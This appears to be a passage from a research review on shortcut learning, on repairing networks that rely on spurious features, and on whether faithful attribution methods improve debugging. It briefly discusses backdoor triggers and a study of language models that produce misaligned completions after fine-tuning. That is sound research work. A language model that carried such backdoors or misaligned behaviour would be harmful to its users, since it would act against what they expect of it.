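In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested Just Train Twice, a method that retrains a network with more weight on the examples it got wrong. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 20.0 to 71.2 percent. The repair closed the gap for unusual backgrounds, but the gap for unusual objects widened to 16.4 percentage points.

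Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark but none of the validation images do. Adding a watermark to the validation images raised carton accuracy by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 52 points for a version trained on restyled images, which are meant to reduce reliance on texture. But the watermark lowered overall accuracy by only 17.3 points for the restyled version, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary one. Whether the repair made the network rely more on the watermark therefore depends partly on the measure.

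Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Suppose a linear model has one legitimate feature and two spurious ones, and all three equal 1 in the only training example, whose target is 2. To fit this example, the three weights must add up to 2. Training that favors small weights divides the total equally, so each is 2/3. If the developer removes one spurious feature, the two remaining weights must still add up to 2, so each becomes 1 and the model relies 50% more on the remaining spurious feature.

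In one experiment, the task was to recognise lipstick in photographs of celebrities, with hair colour and earrings as spurious features. After hair colour was removed, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell modestly, from 37.0 to 33.3 percent.

Alavi shows that accuracy can also fall without the network relying more on any feature. Suppose the animal contributes 1 point to the score, the background 1.5 and a watermark 2, each positive if it points to the right class and negative otherwise. If only the watermark is misleading, the score is 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the photograph is classified correctly. Once the background no longer counts, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the photograph is misclassified. The watermark's weight is still 2, but the background no longer helps to offset it.

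In general, removing a shortcut of strength s causes the model to misclassify such a photograph when the shortcut favored the right class and the old score was between 0 and s. The lowest possible score always rises. In this example, it goes from 1 − 1.5 − 2 = −2.5 to −1. The theory covers only simple linear models, but Alavi saw the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and watermarks.

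| Shortcuts removed | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Removing either shortcut made the other more harmful in cases where only the other was misleading, but removing both worked best. If a repair lowers performance in some cases, the developer should therefore look for a second shortcut before undoing it. Researchers do not yet understand well how several shortcuts interact. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one.

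### When some groups lose accuracy

Khani and Liang also found that accuracy can fall even without a second shortcut. They had one network recognise lipstick from a photograph and a separate label for earrings, and another from the photograph alone. The table gives the accuracy of both networks.

| Group | Share of people | With earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
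| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 1 point, and accuracy on the worst group rose by 25.8 points. But accuracy on people with both lipstick and earrings fell by 10.9 points, which neither of those figures shows.

That loss does not necessarily mean the second network is worse at recognising lipstick. Khani and Liang also scored the networks more strictly, counting an answer as correct only if it stayed right whichever earrings label the network received. By that standard, the first network's accuracy on people with both fell from 95.0 to 76.4 percent, below the second network's 84.1, so much of the first network's advantage had come from the label. The second network may still have used the earrings themselves, because the test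 did not remove them from the photographs.

The remedy was self-training. The network that had the label gave answers for 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a network without it learned from those answers and the original data. Overall accuracy recovered to 83.2 percent, but accuracy for people with both reached only 85.2 percent. The original training set had 1,000 labelled photographs. Collecting more data may also help, because in another experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

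### Testing the repair without the explanation

The retest should measure the network's behaviour and avoid the explanation that guided the repair. It has four steps.

1. Change the feature. On images that played no part in the repair, replace it with the version typical of another class and keep everything else the same. Record how often the label changes and how far the score moves. For a backdoor, add the trigger.
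2. Measure worst-group accuracy or attack success rate, along with the accuracy of every other group.
3. Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs and compare it with the accuracy before the repair.
4. Search the repaired network for other faults, preferably with a different explanation method.

The next table uses invented figures for two repairs of a bird and dog network. Repair A penalises the heatmap, and repair B adds photographs with unusual backgrounds to the training data.

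| Measure (invented figures) | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the heatmap's score on the background | 70% | 8% | 25% |
| Labels that change when sky and bamboo are swapped | 80% | 78% | 6% |
| Labels that change when one sky replaces another, or one bamboo another | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 15% | 17% | 88% |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 98% | 97% | 95% |

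The swap test shows that repair A changed almost nothing, while repair B removed most of the reliance and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. A developer who looked only at the heatmap and ordinary accuracy would wrongly choose repair A, which has the better heatmap.

The third row controls for the effect of editing itself. Any large edit can change the score, even if it changes nothing that should affect the network's output. Alavi's automated search at first used flips, crops and colour changes as controls, and it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits as shortcuts. The false confirmations disappeared when the controls were harmless edits of the same type as the edit being tested, such as swapping one background for another of its kind.

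Swapping an image's background is usually a better test than deleting it. *ExMap* (2024), a method that uses heatmaps to make networks more robust, includes a test on bird photographs with the backgrounds removed. This test is independent of the heatmaps, but it has the same weakness as deletion tests of explanations, because the altered images are unlike the training photographs. Swapping also creates examples of rare groups, which helps when there are too few real ones to test.

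An edit to a test image can fail without anyone noticing. When Alavi used an image generator to change backgrounds, an automatic check accepted many of the results, but only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits had changed the type of background. A network that relied entirely on the background could seem largely repaired, because most of the edited images would still show the same type of background. Edits that damaged the animal would make a sound network look faulty. A person should therefore check a random sample of the edited images.

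The developer should also check scores as well as labels. Suppose the animal and eight shortcuts each contribute 1 point. Swapping any one shortcut lowers the score from 9 to 7 but doesn't change the label. Alavi trained networks on images with eight such shortcuts. A test that counted changed labels found none of the shortcuts in 3 of 5 runs. A test that measured the change in score found all eight.

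A small test can miss a fault that remains. If a trigger still works 3 percent of the time, there is about a 5 percent chance that it will fail on all 100 test images. The developer should also avoid using the retest to choose between many versions of a repair, because this favors versions that pass the test even if the fault remains. Keeping a final set of images aside until the end avoids this problem.

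The last step matters because the first three check only faults the developer already knows about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same criticism of the usual evaluations, and warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. In one of Alavi's runs, the search found the watermark only after the repair had dealt with the background, so the developer should repeat the search after each repair. For backdoors, even a thorough search leaves more doubt, because a low attack success rate applies only to the triggers the developer has tried.

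## Do more faithful explanations lead to better debugging?

According to He and colleagues, debugging with faithful explanation methods "performs much better for detecting and correcting accuracy and security problems". Their debugging experiment tests only part of this claim, because it checks whether a heatmap marks a background that a network relies on but doesn't repair the network.

### Airplanes on coasts and cats in bedrooms

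He et al. cut airplanes and cats out of photographs and pasted every airplane onto a coast and every cat into a bedroom. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80 percent of these pictures, then tested it on other combinations of object and background.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Airplane on coast, cat in bedroom | 96.65% |
| Cat on coast, airplane in bedroom | 64.55% |
| Airplane or cat without a background | 58.45% |
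| Coast or bedroom without an object | 90.10% |

The network did well on backgrounds alone and only slightly better than guessing on objects alone, so it relied mainly on the background. The figure for swapped pairs is harder to interpret because it depends on which answer was scored as correct. He and colleagues number the labels by the order in which they list the image sets, which suggests that they scored "airplane" as the correct answer for a cat on a coast. If so, the network's answer matched the background in about 65 percent of the swapped pictures and the object in the rest. If they scored the object instead, its answer matched the object more often, which would fit poorly with the other rows.

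They then compared integrated gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared applied to integrated gradients. On this network, the second method scored higher on the trend tests, which check whether an explanation changes in step with the network's behaviour. Its heatmaps also matched a mask of the background more closely, with a structural similarity of 0.8112 compared with 0.2453 for integrated gradients.

The two rankings agree, but with only two methods, they would agree half the time by chance. The mask is also only roughly right. In the example that He and colleagues show, integrated gradients marked both the sky and the airplane, which may be accurate for a network that sometimes relies on the object. There was also no comparison with a sound network, so a method that marks the background regardless of what the network has learned would have scored just as well.

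He and colleagues present a security case study in which their vulnerability detector correctly flagged a piece of code with 95 percent probability. Integrated gradients highlighted a function that copies text and the variables it uses, while Kernel SHAP highlighted a data type and a bracket. The researchers note that the code lacked the size of one buffer and suggest that including it could improve the detector, but they did not retrain the detector to check. The case also favours integrated gradients partly because its explanation makes sense to a programmer, which is a test of plausibility.

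An attacker can also alter an input to make the explanation misleading. He and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that kept the network's output nearly the same but moved the heatmap to a square in the top left corner. This worked against most explanation methods. Moving the heatmap took a larger change for integrated gradients than for the input gradient, but the change was still too small for people to notice.

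On CIFAR-10, LIME resisted the attack, as did Anchor, which has a formal guarantee of stability, although their average trend scores were only 0.51 and 0.23. But the images were designed only to fool the input gradient, so a direct attack on LIME might have succeeded. A developer who expects tampering needs an explanation that is both faithful and stable.

### How the standard of comparison changes the ranking

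In their 2020 bird and dog experiment, Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with a background mask. Integrated gradients scored highest of 15 methods, at 0.70, the opposite of its rank in He and colleagues' similar experiment. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored lowest, below 0.1. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients, whereas the related method that did so well in He and colleagues' experiment averages squared integrated gradients.

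The ranking reversed even within the 2020 experiment. When Adebayo and colleagues weighted the mask by each method's own heatmap of the empty background, VarGrad scored highest at 0.98 and SmoothGrad-Squared second at 0.89, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.85.

Squaring probably explains much of this reversal. Suppose four background pixels have gradients of 1, 2, 1 and 4. Dividing by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. Squaring the gradients first gives 0.06, 0.25, 0.06 and 1, so most of the background looks nearly blank. This map poorly matches an evenly white mask, but it can closely match another map the same method made of the same background.

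The weighted mask therefore gives high scores for consistency. An edge detector would find the same edges in the background with or without a dog in front of it, so it could score well without using the network. The plain mask has a different fault, which is that it counts every part of the sky as equally important. A developer who chose a method by its score on one mask could pick one that ranks near the bottom on the other.

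Guided backpropagation is harder to reconcile with the claim that more faithful explanations lead to better debugging. It fails the test of randomising a network's weights because its maps hardly depend on the higher layers. But in 2022, when Adebayo and colleagues tested four methods on networks that relied on a hospital tag, guided backpropagation marked the tag best. On hand X-rays, its similarity to the ideal map was 0.81, and none of the other three methods scored above 0.67.

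It also marked the tag more when the network did not rely on it. The next table shows the similarity for a spurious network minus the similarity for a normal one, both measured on tagged images against the ideal map. A larger difference means the method separates the two networks better.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09 | 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09 | 0.71 − 0.76 = −0.05 |
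| SmoothGrad | 0.66 − 0.53 = 0.13 | 0.49 − 0.48 = 0.01 | 0.76 − 0.73 = 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 − 0.46 = 0.21 | 0.47 − 0.41 = 0.06 | 0.79 − 0.77 = 0.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 − 0.61 = 0.20 | 0.76 − 0.63 = 0.13 | 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07 |

Guided backpropagation had the largest difference on knees and dogs and nearly the largest on hands. This comparison is rough because equal differences in structural similarity don't necessarily mean the same thing, but it suggests that the method's high scores came from more than a tendency to mark tags. The spurious and normal networks were trained on different images, so their lower layers, which guided backpropagation depends on, may also have differed.

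A developer normally has only one network, so they have no second map for comparison. If the map strongly marks a tag, they could end up repairing a network that has no fault. Guided backpropagation also gave the two networks more similar maps than the other methods did. Its success is therefore limited to confirming a visible fault that someone already suspects, but it shows that a method can fail one test of faithfulness and still help with one debugging task.

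### Faithfulness scores and usefulness to people

A more faithful method may not help people more, even when its explanations contain better information. In the 2020 study, testers were better at telling a sound network from a faulty one with input gradients than with integrated gradients. Yet trend tests by He and colleagues rank integrated gradients as more faithful than input gradients on small photographs. By that ranking, the less faithful method helped people more. The 2020 study was small and used different networks from those in the trend tests, so this is only weak evidence against the claim that more faithful explanations lead to better debugging.

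Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in which people did no better on image tasks with heatmaps than with the most similar training photographs, even though those photographs don't show which pixels the network used. This suggests that a more accurate heatmap may not be enough if people can't use it to make better decisions.

An explanation's plausibility to people is no substitute for a faithfulness score. *ICE* (2026) measured both for attributions in three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The task was to judge how two sentences relate, and annotators had marked the words they considered important. The correlation between an attribution's faithfulness and its overlap with these words was between −0.02 and 0.03 in every case, so choosing the explanations that best matched the annotators' would not have helped to find the faithful ones.

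The same work also shows how much a faithfulness score can depend on how testers remove words. One test deleted the words a model attended to most, and another replaced them with retrieved text. For Llama 3.2, selecting words by attention beat selecting them at random 86.4 percent of the time with deletion but only 42.6 percent with replacement. For Qwen on the same task, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 percent. Changing the test could therefore reverse which explanations a study classes as "more faithful" and "less faithful".

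### Better concept directions and better repairs

Evidence about repair comes mainly from studies of concept directions. RR-ClArC fine-tunes a network while penalizing its sensitivity along the direction of a spurious feature. Researchers can estimate this direction in several ways while keeping the network, data and repair method the same, so the comparison is much better controlled than one between different kinds of heatmap.

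The usual estimate is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates images with the feature from images without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that this is the wrong goal, because the direction that separates two groups best need not be the one that leads from one group to the other. Their pattern-based estimate is

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

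where a(x) holds the activations for image x, t is 1 if the image contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the bars mark averages. This points from the average activation without the feature to the average activation with it.

The direction a classifier uses to detect a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature changes the activations. For example, let a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, where t is 1 if an image contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and n is random variation in lighting. A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by computing a₁ − a₂ = t, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding the feature to an image changes the activations by (1, 0), which is the direction the pattern-based estimate finds with enough data.

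Suppose the rest of the network computes the score w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. With the classifier's direction, the RR-ClArC penalty is (w₁ − w₂)². This penalty is 0 for the weights (1, 1), although adding the feature still raises the score by 1. With the true direction, the penalty is w₁², which is 0 only if the network stops responding to the feature. The classifier's direction can also cause a false alarm. A concept sensitivity test along (1, −1) gives −1 for a network with weights (0, 1), even though that network ignores the feature.

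Pahde and colleagues tested concept sensitivity on synthetic pictures of birds. A single part, such as the beak or wing, defined each class and all other parts were random, so the networks had to use that part. Pattern-based directions fully detected this reliance in all three networks. The classifiers' directions understated it in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, but every kind of direction worked in ResNet-18.

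Dreyer and colleagues measured how well the estimates matched the true direction in the three tasks where they had added the spurious feature themselves. They took the true direction to be the average change in activations when they added the feature to each image, and computed the cosine of the angle between it and each estimate. In VGG-16, the cosine was above 0.9 (an angle of less than 26 degrees) for the pattern-based direction and below 0.6 (more than 53 degrees) for the others.

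When each direction was mapped back onto the images as a heatmap, all the estimates seemed to highlight the added features about equally well. A developer who chose a direction by looking at these heatmaps would have had no reason to prefer the accurate one.

The choice of direction affected the repair. In all three tasks with VGG-16, RR-ClArC gave the highest accuracy on images containing the feature when it used the pattern-based direction. Pahde and colleagues' results for VGG-16 agree, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2 percentage points. Their results for two other networks are less consistent. In the table, "classifiers" gives the range over four ordinary ways of fitting the direction.

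| Network | Spurious feature | Images with the feature: no repair | Classifiers | Pattern | Clean images: no repair | Classifiers | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Brightness | 48% | 67–74% | 67% | 76% | 73–77% | 75% |
| ResNet-18 | Timestamp | 54% | 54–60% | 73% | 84% | 82–84% | 76% |
| ResNet-18 | Sticking plaster | 79% | 79% | 79% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 47–50% | 61% | 79% | 79% | 74% |
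| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 54–55% | 61% | 87% | 86–87% | 86% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Sticking plaster | 82% | 82% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 84% |

The pattern-based direction was clearly better on images with the feature in three of the six cases. For brightness in ResNet-18, it did as well as the worst of the ordinary directions. Pahde and colleagues think this may be because useful signals overlapped with the brightness direction. The plasters had little effect on these two networks in the first place, so there was little to repair.

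Some of the gains also came with lower accuracy on other images. For the timestamp in ResNet-18, the pattern-based repair was 13 points more accurate than the best ordinary one on images with a timestamp, but 7 points less accurate on clean images. It would have the higher overall accuracy only if more than about 35 percent of images had a timestamp, and in training only 1 percent of the melanoma images did.

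A penalty that uses a better direction may act more strongly than one of the same size that uses a worse direction. Dreyer and colleagues found that as the penalty gets stronger, accuracy on images with the feature rises and then falls. Comparing the directions over a range of penalty strengths, at equal accuracy on clean images, would show whether a better direction gives a better trade-off or just a stronger repair.

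An accurate direction is not the best one for every step of debugging. In the example with two activations, the classifier's direction identifies the affected images perfectly, while the pattern-based direction ranks images by t + n, which causes mistakes when the lighting varies a lot. The classifiers also separated images with and without the feature better in Pahde and colleagues' tests. Pahde and colleagues recommend the ordinary classifier directions for tasks that depend on detecting a concept.

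In the later medical study, Pahde and colleagues recommend pattern-based directions, which they consider more robust. They also rank images along a concept direction so that experts can check the ones most likely to contain the concept. A developer could use a separate direction for each purpose.

These experiments show that estimating a feature's direction in the activations more accurately often improves repairs that use the estimate. This is a narrower claim than He and colleagues make, because by faithfulness they mean how much the network relies on the feature, which the accuracy of the direction does not measure. Much of the evidence also comes from one group of researchers and from features they added themselves.

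### Choosing internal parts by their effect

Researchers can also use attribution to decide which parts of a network to change. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI study language models that behave badly after problematic fine-tuning. Earlier work at OpenAI selected the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the models before and after fine-tuning. The newer method uses attribution to select features instead.

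The two rules can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose fine-tuning raises one feature's activity by 5 and another's by 1. The first feature has no effect on the harmful answer, while each unit of the second adds 2 to that answer's score. Ranking by activity difference puts the first feature higher. An attribution that multiplies each change by its effect per unit gives 0 and 2, which correctly puts the second higher. This could be one reason why the features that Mahmoud and colleagues selected by activity difference suppressed some backdoors and had no effect on others.

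However, an attribution can be correct about a component's contribution and still mislead someone who wants to change the output. *reward-lens* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For 64 components, it compared each component's attribution with the effect of patching, which replaces the component's activity with activity from another run. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 in one model. In another, it was 0.13 for correctness and 0.08 for safety.

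The components with the largest attributions were in late layers, and patching them had almost no effect because parallel paths compensated. The components with the largest patching effects were in early layers and had unremarkable attributions. Attribution here measured direct contribution to the final score, so a developer relying on perfectly accurate attributions could still look in the wrong layer.

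Yang and colleagues avoid some of this problem by combining attribution with the direction of the planned edit. The best layer was among their top three suggestions for every ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B4 network, and for 80 percent of the ResNet-34 networks. They approximated integrated gradients with only two steps along the path from the corrupted image to the clean one, and report that accuracy did not suffer. Choosing one layer out of 8 to 16 may need only a rough attribution, so a more precise one might not improve the repair. They did not test this by making the attribution better or worse.

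*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) compares two scoring rules by the repairs they lead to. It studies diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over several rounds. Each rule selects words in the model's written reasoning to mask again, so the model can rewrite them and perhaps correct its answer. One rule works backwards by masking the answer, and the other directly scores how the reasoning affects the answer. The experiment also included controls with the same number of words and amount of computation.

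The direct score was better at ranking important words first, but neither rule found a small set of words whose replacement was enough for the repair. This suggests that an explanation shouldn't be judged by its ranking alone. The repair changes only one piece of text and leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the fault could return with the next question.

### An experiment that would test the claim

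A direct test has to vary faithfulness and keep everything else the same. Comparing integrated gradients with LIME does not isolate faithfulness, because their maps also differ in smoothness and in how large an area they mark. It would be better to start with one faithful explanation and make it less faithful by known amounts.

1. Train many networks with known faults, including visible spurious features, features with no location such as brightness, and backdoors. Add sound networks to measure false alarms.
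2. Produce the best available explanation of each network and check it by changing the input or activations.
3. Make several less faithful versions. For a heatmap, exchange the scores of a fixed share of patches, so that the map keeps the same values and patch size. For a concept direction, turn it by a fixed angle.
4. Use each version in the same repair, with the same images and the same number of attempts to choose settings. Include a random explanation and a repair without any explanation.
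5. Measure worst-group accuracy or attack success rate, along with accuracy on the other groups, using images that played no part in the repair.

The check in step 2 can use the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). An attribution is faithful for a given set of interventions if it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance and if training has prepared the network for the altered inputs. The second condition excludes the unfamiliar images that make deletion tests unreliable. For debugging, the interventions should resemble the planned repair. If the repair will change the weights of one layer, the explanation should predict the effects of changing those weights.

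The experiment needs to test explanations at several levels of faithfulness because debugging may not improve steadily as faithfulness increases. For example, suppose we repair the bird classifier f = o + 3b, where o is the animal and b the background, by removing an estimated background direction from its activations. If the estimate tilts towards the animal direction (1, 0) by less than about 18 degrees, the repaired classifier labels all four combinations of animal and background correctly. Between 18 and 45 degrees, it labels all four incorrectly. If the estimate tilts the other way, the repair works up to 45 degrees.

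In this case, an experiment would find no benefit from faithfulness if it compared errors of 5 and 15 degrees, but a very large benefit if it compared 15 and 25 degrees. The direction of the error also matters, so the experiment should include several errors in random directions at each size.

The number of networks matters more than the number of images. Suppose worst-group accuracy after repair has a standard deviation of 16 points between networks, similar to the spread between people's sessions in Enouen and Galhotra's study. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point benefit at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment would need about 160 networks for each level of faithfulness. If it instead repaired copies of each faulty network with every explanation, and the results for two explanations had a correlation of 0.8, about 32 networks would be enough.

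A second part of the experiment should give the explanations to developers who don't know which networks are faulty or how faithful each explanation is. They would decide whether each network needs a repair, name the fault and choose what to change. Some maps should be faithful but look odd, and others should be unfaithful but look convincing, so that the researchers can separate the effects of faithfulness and appearance. This part should also include sound networks, because otherwise a developer who rejected every network would seem to have found every fault.
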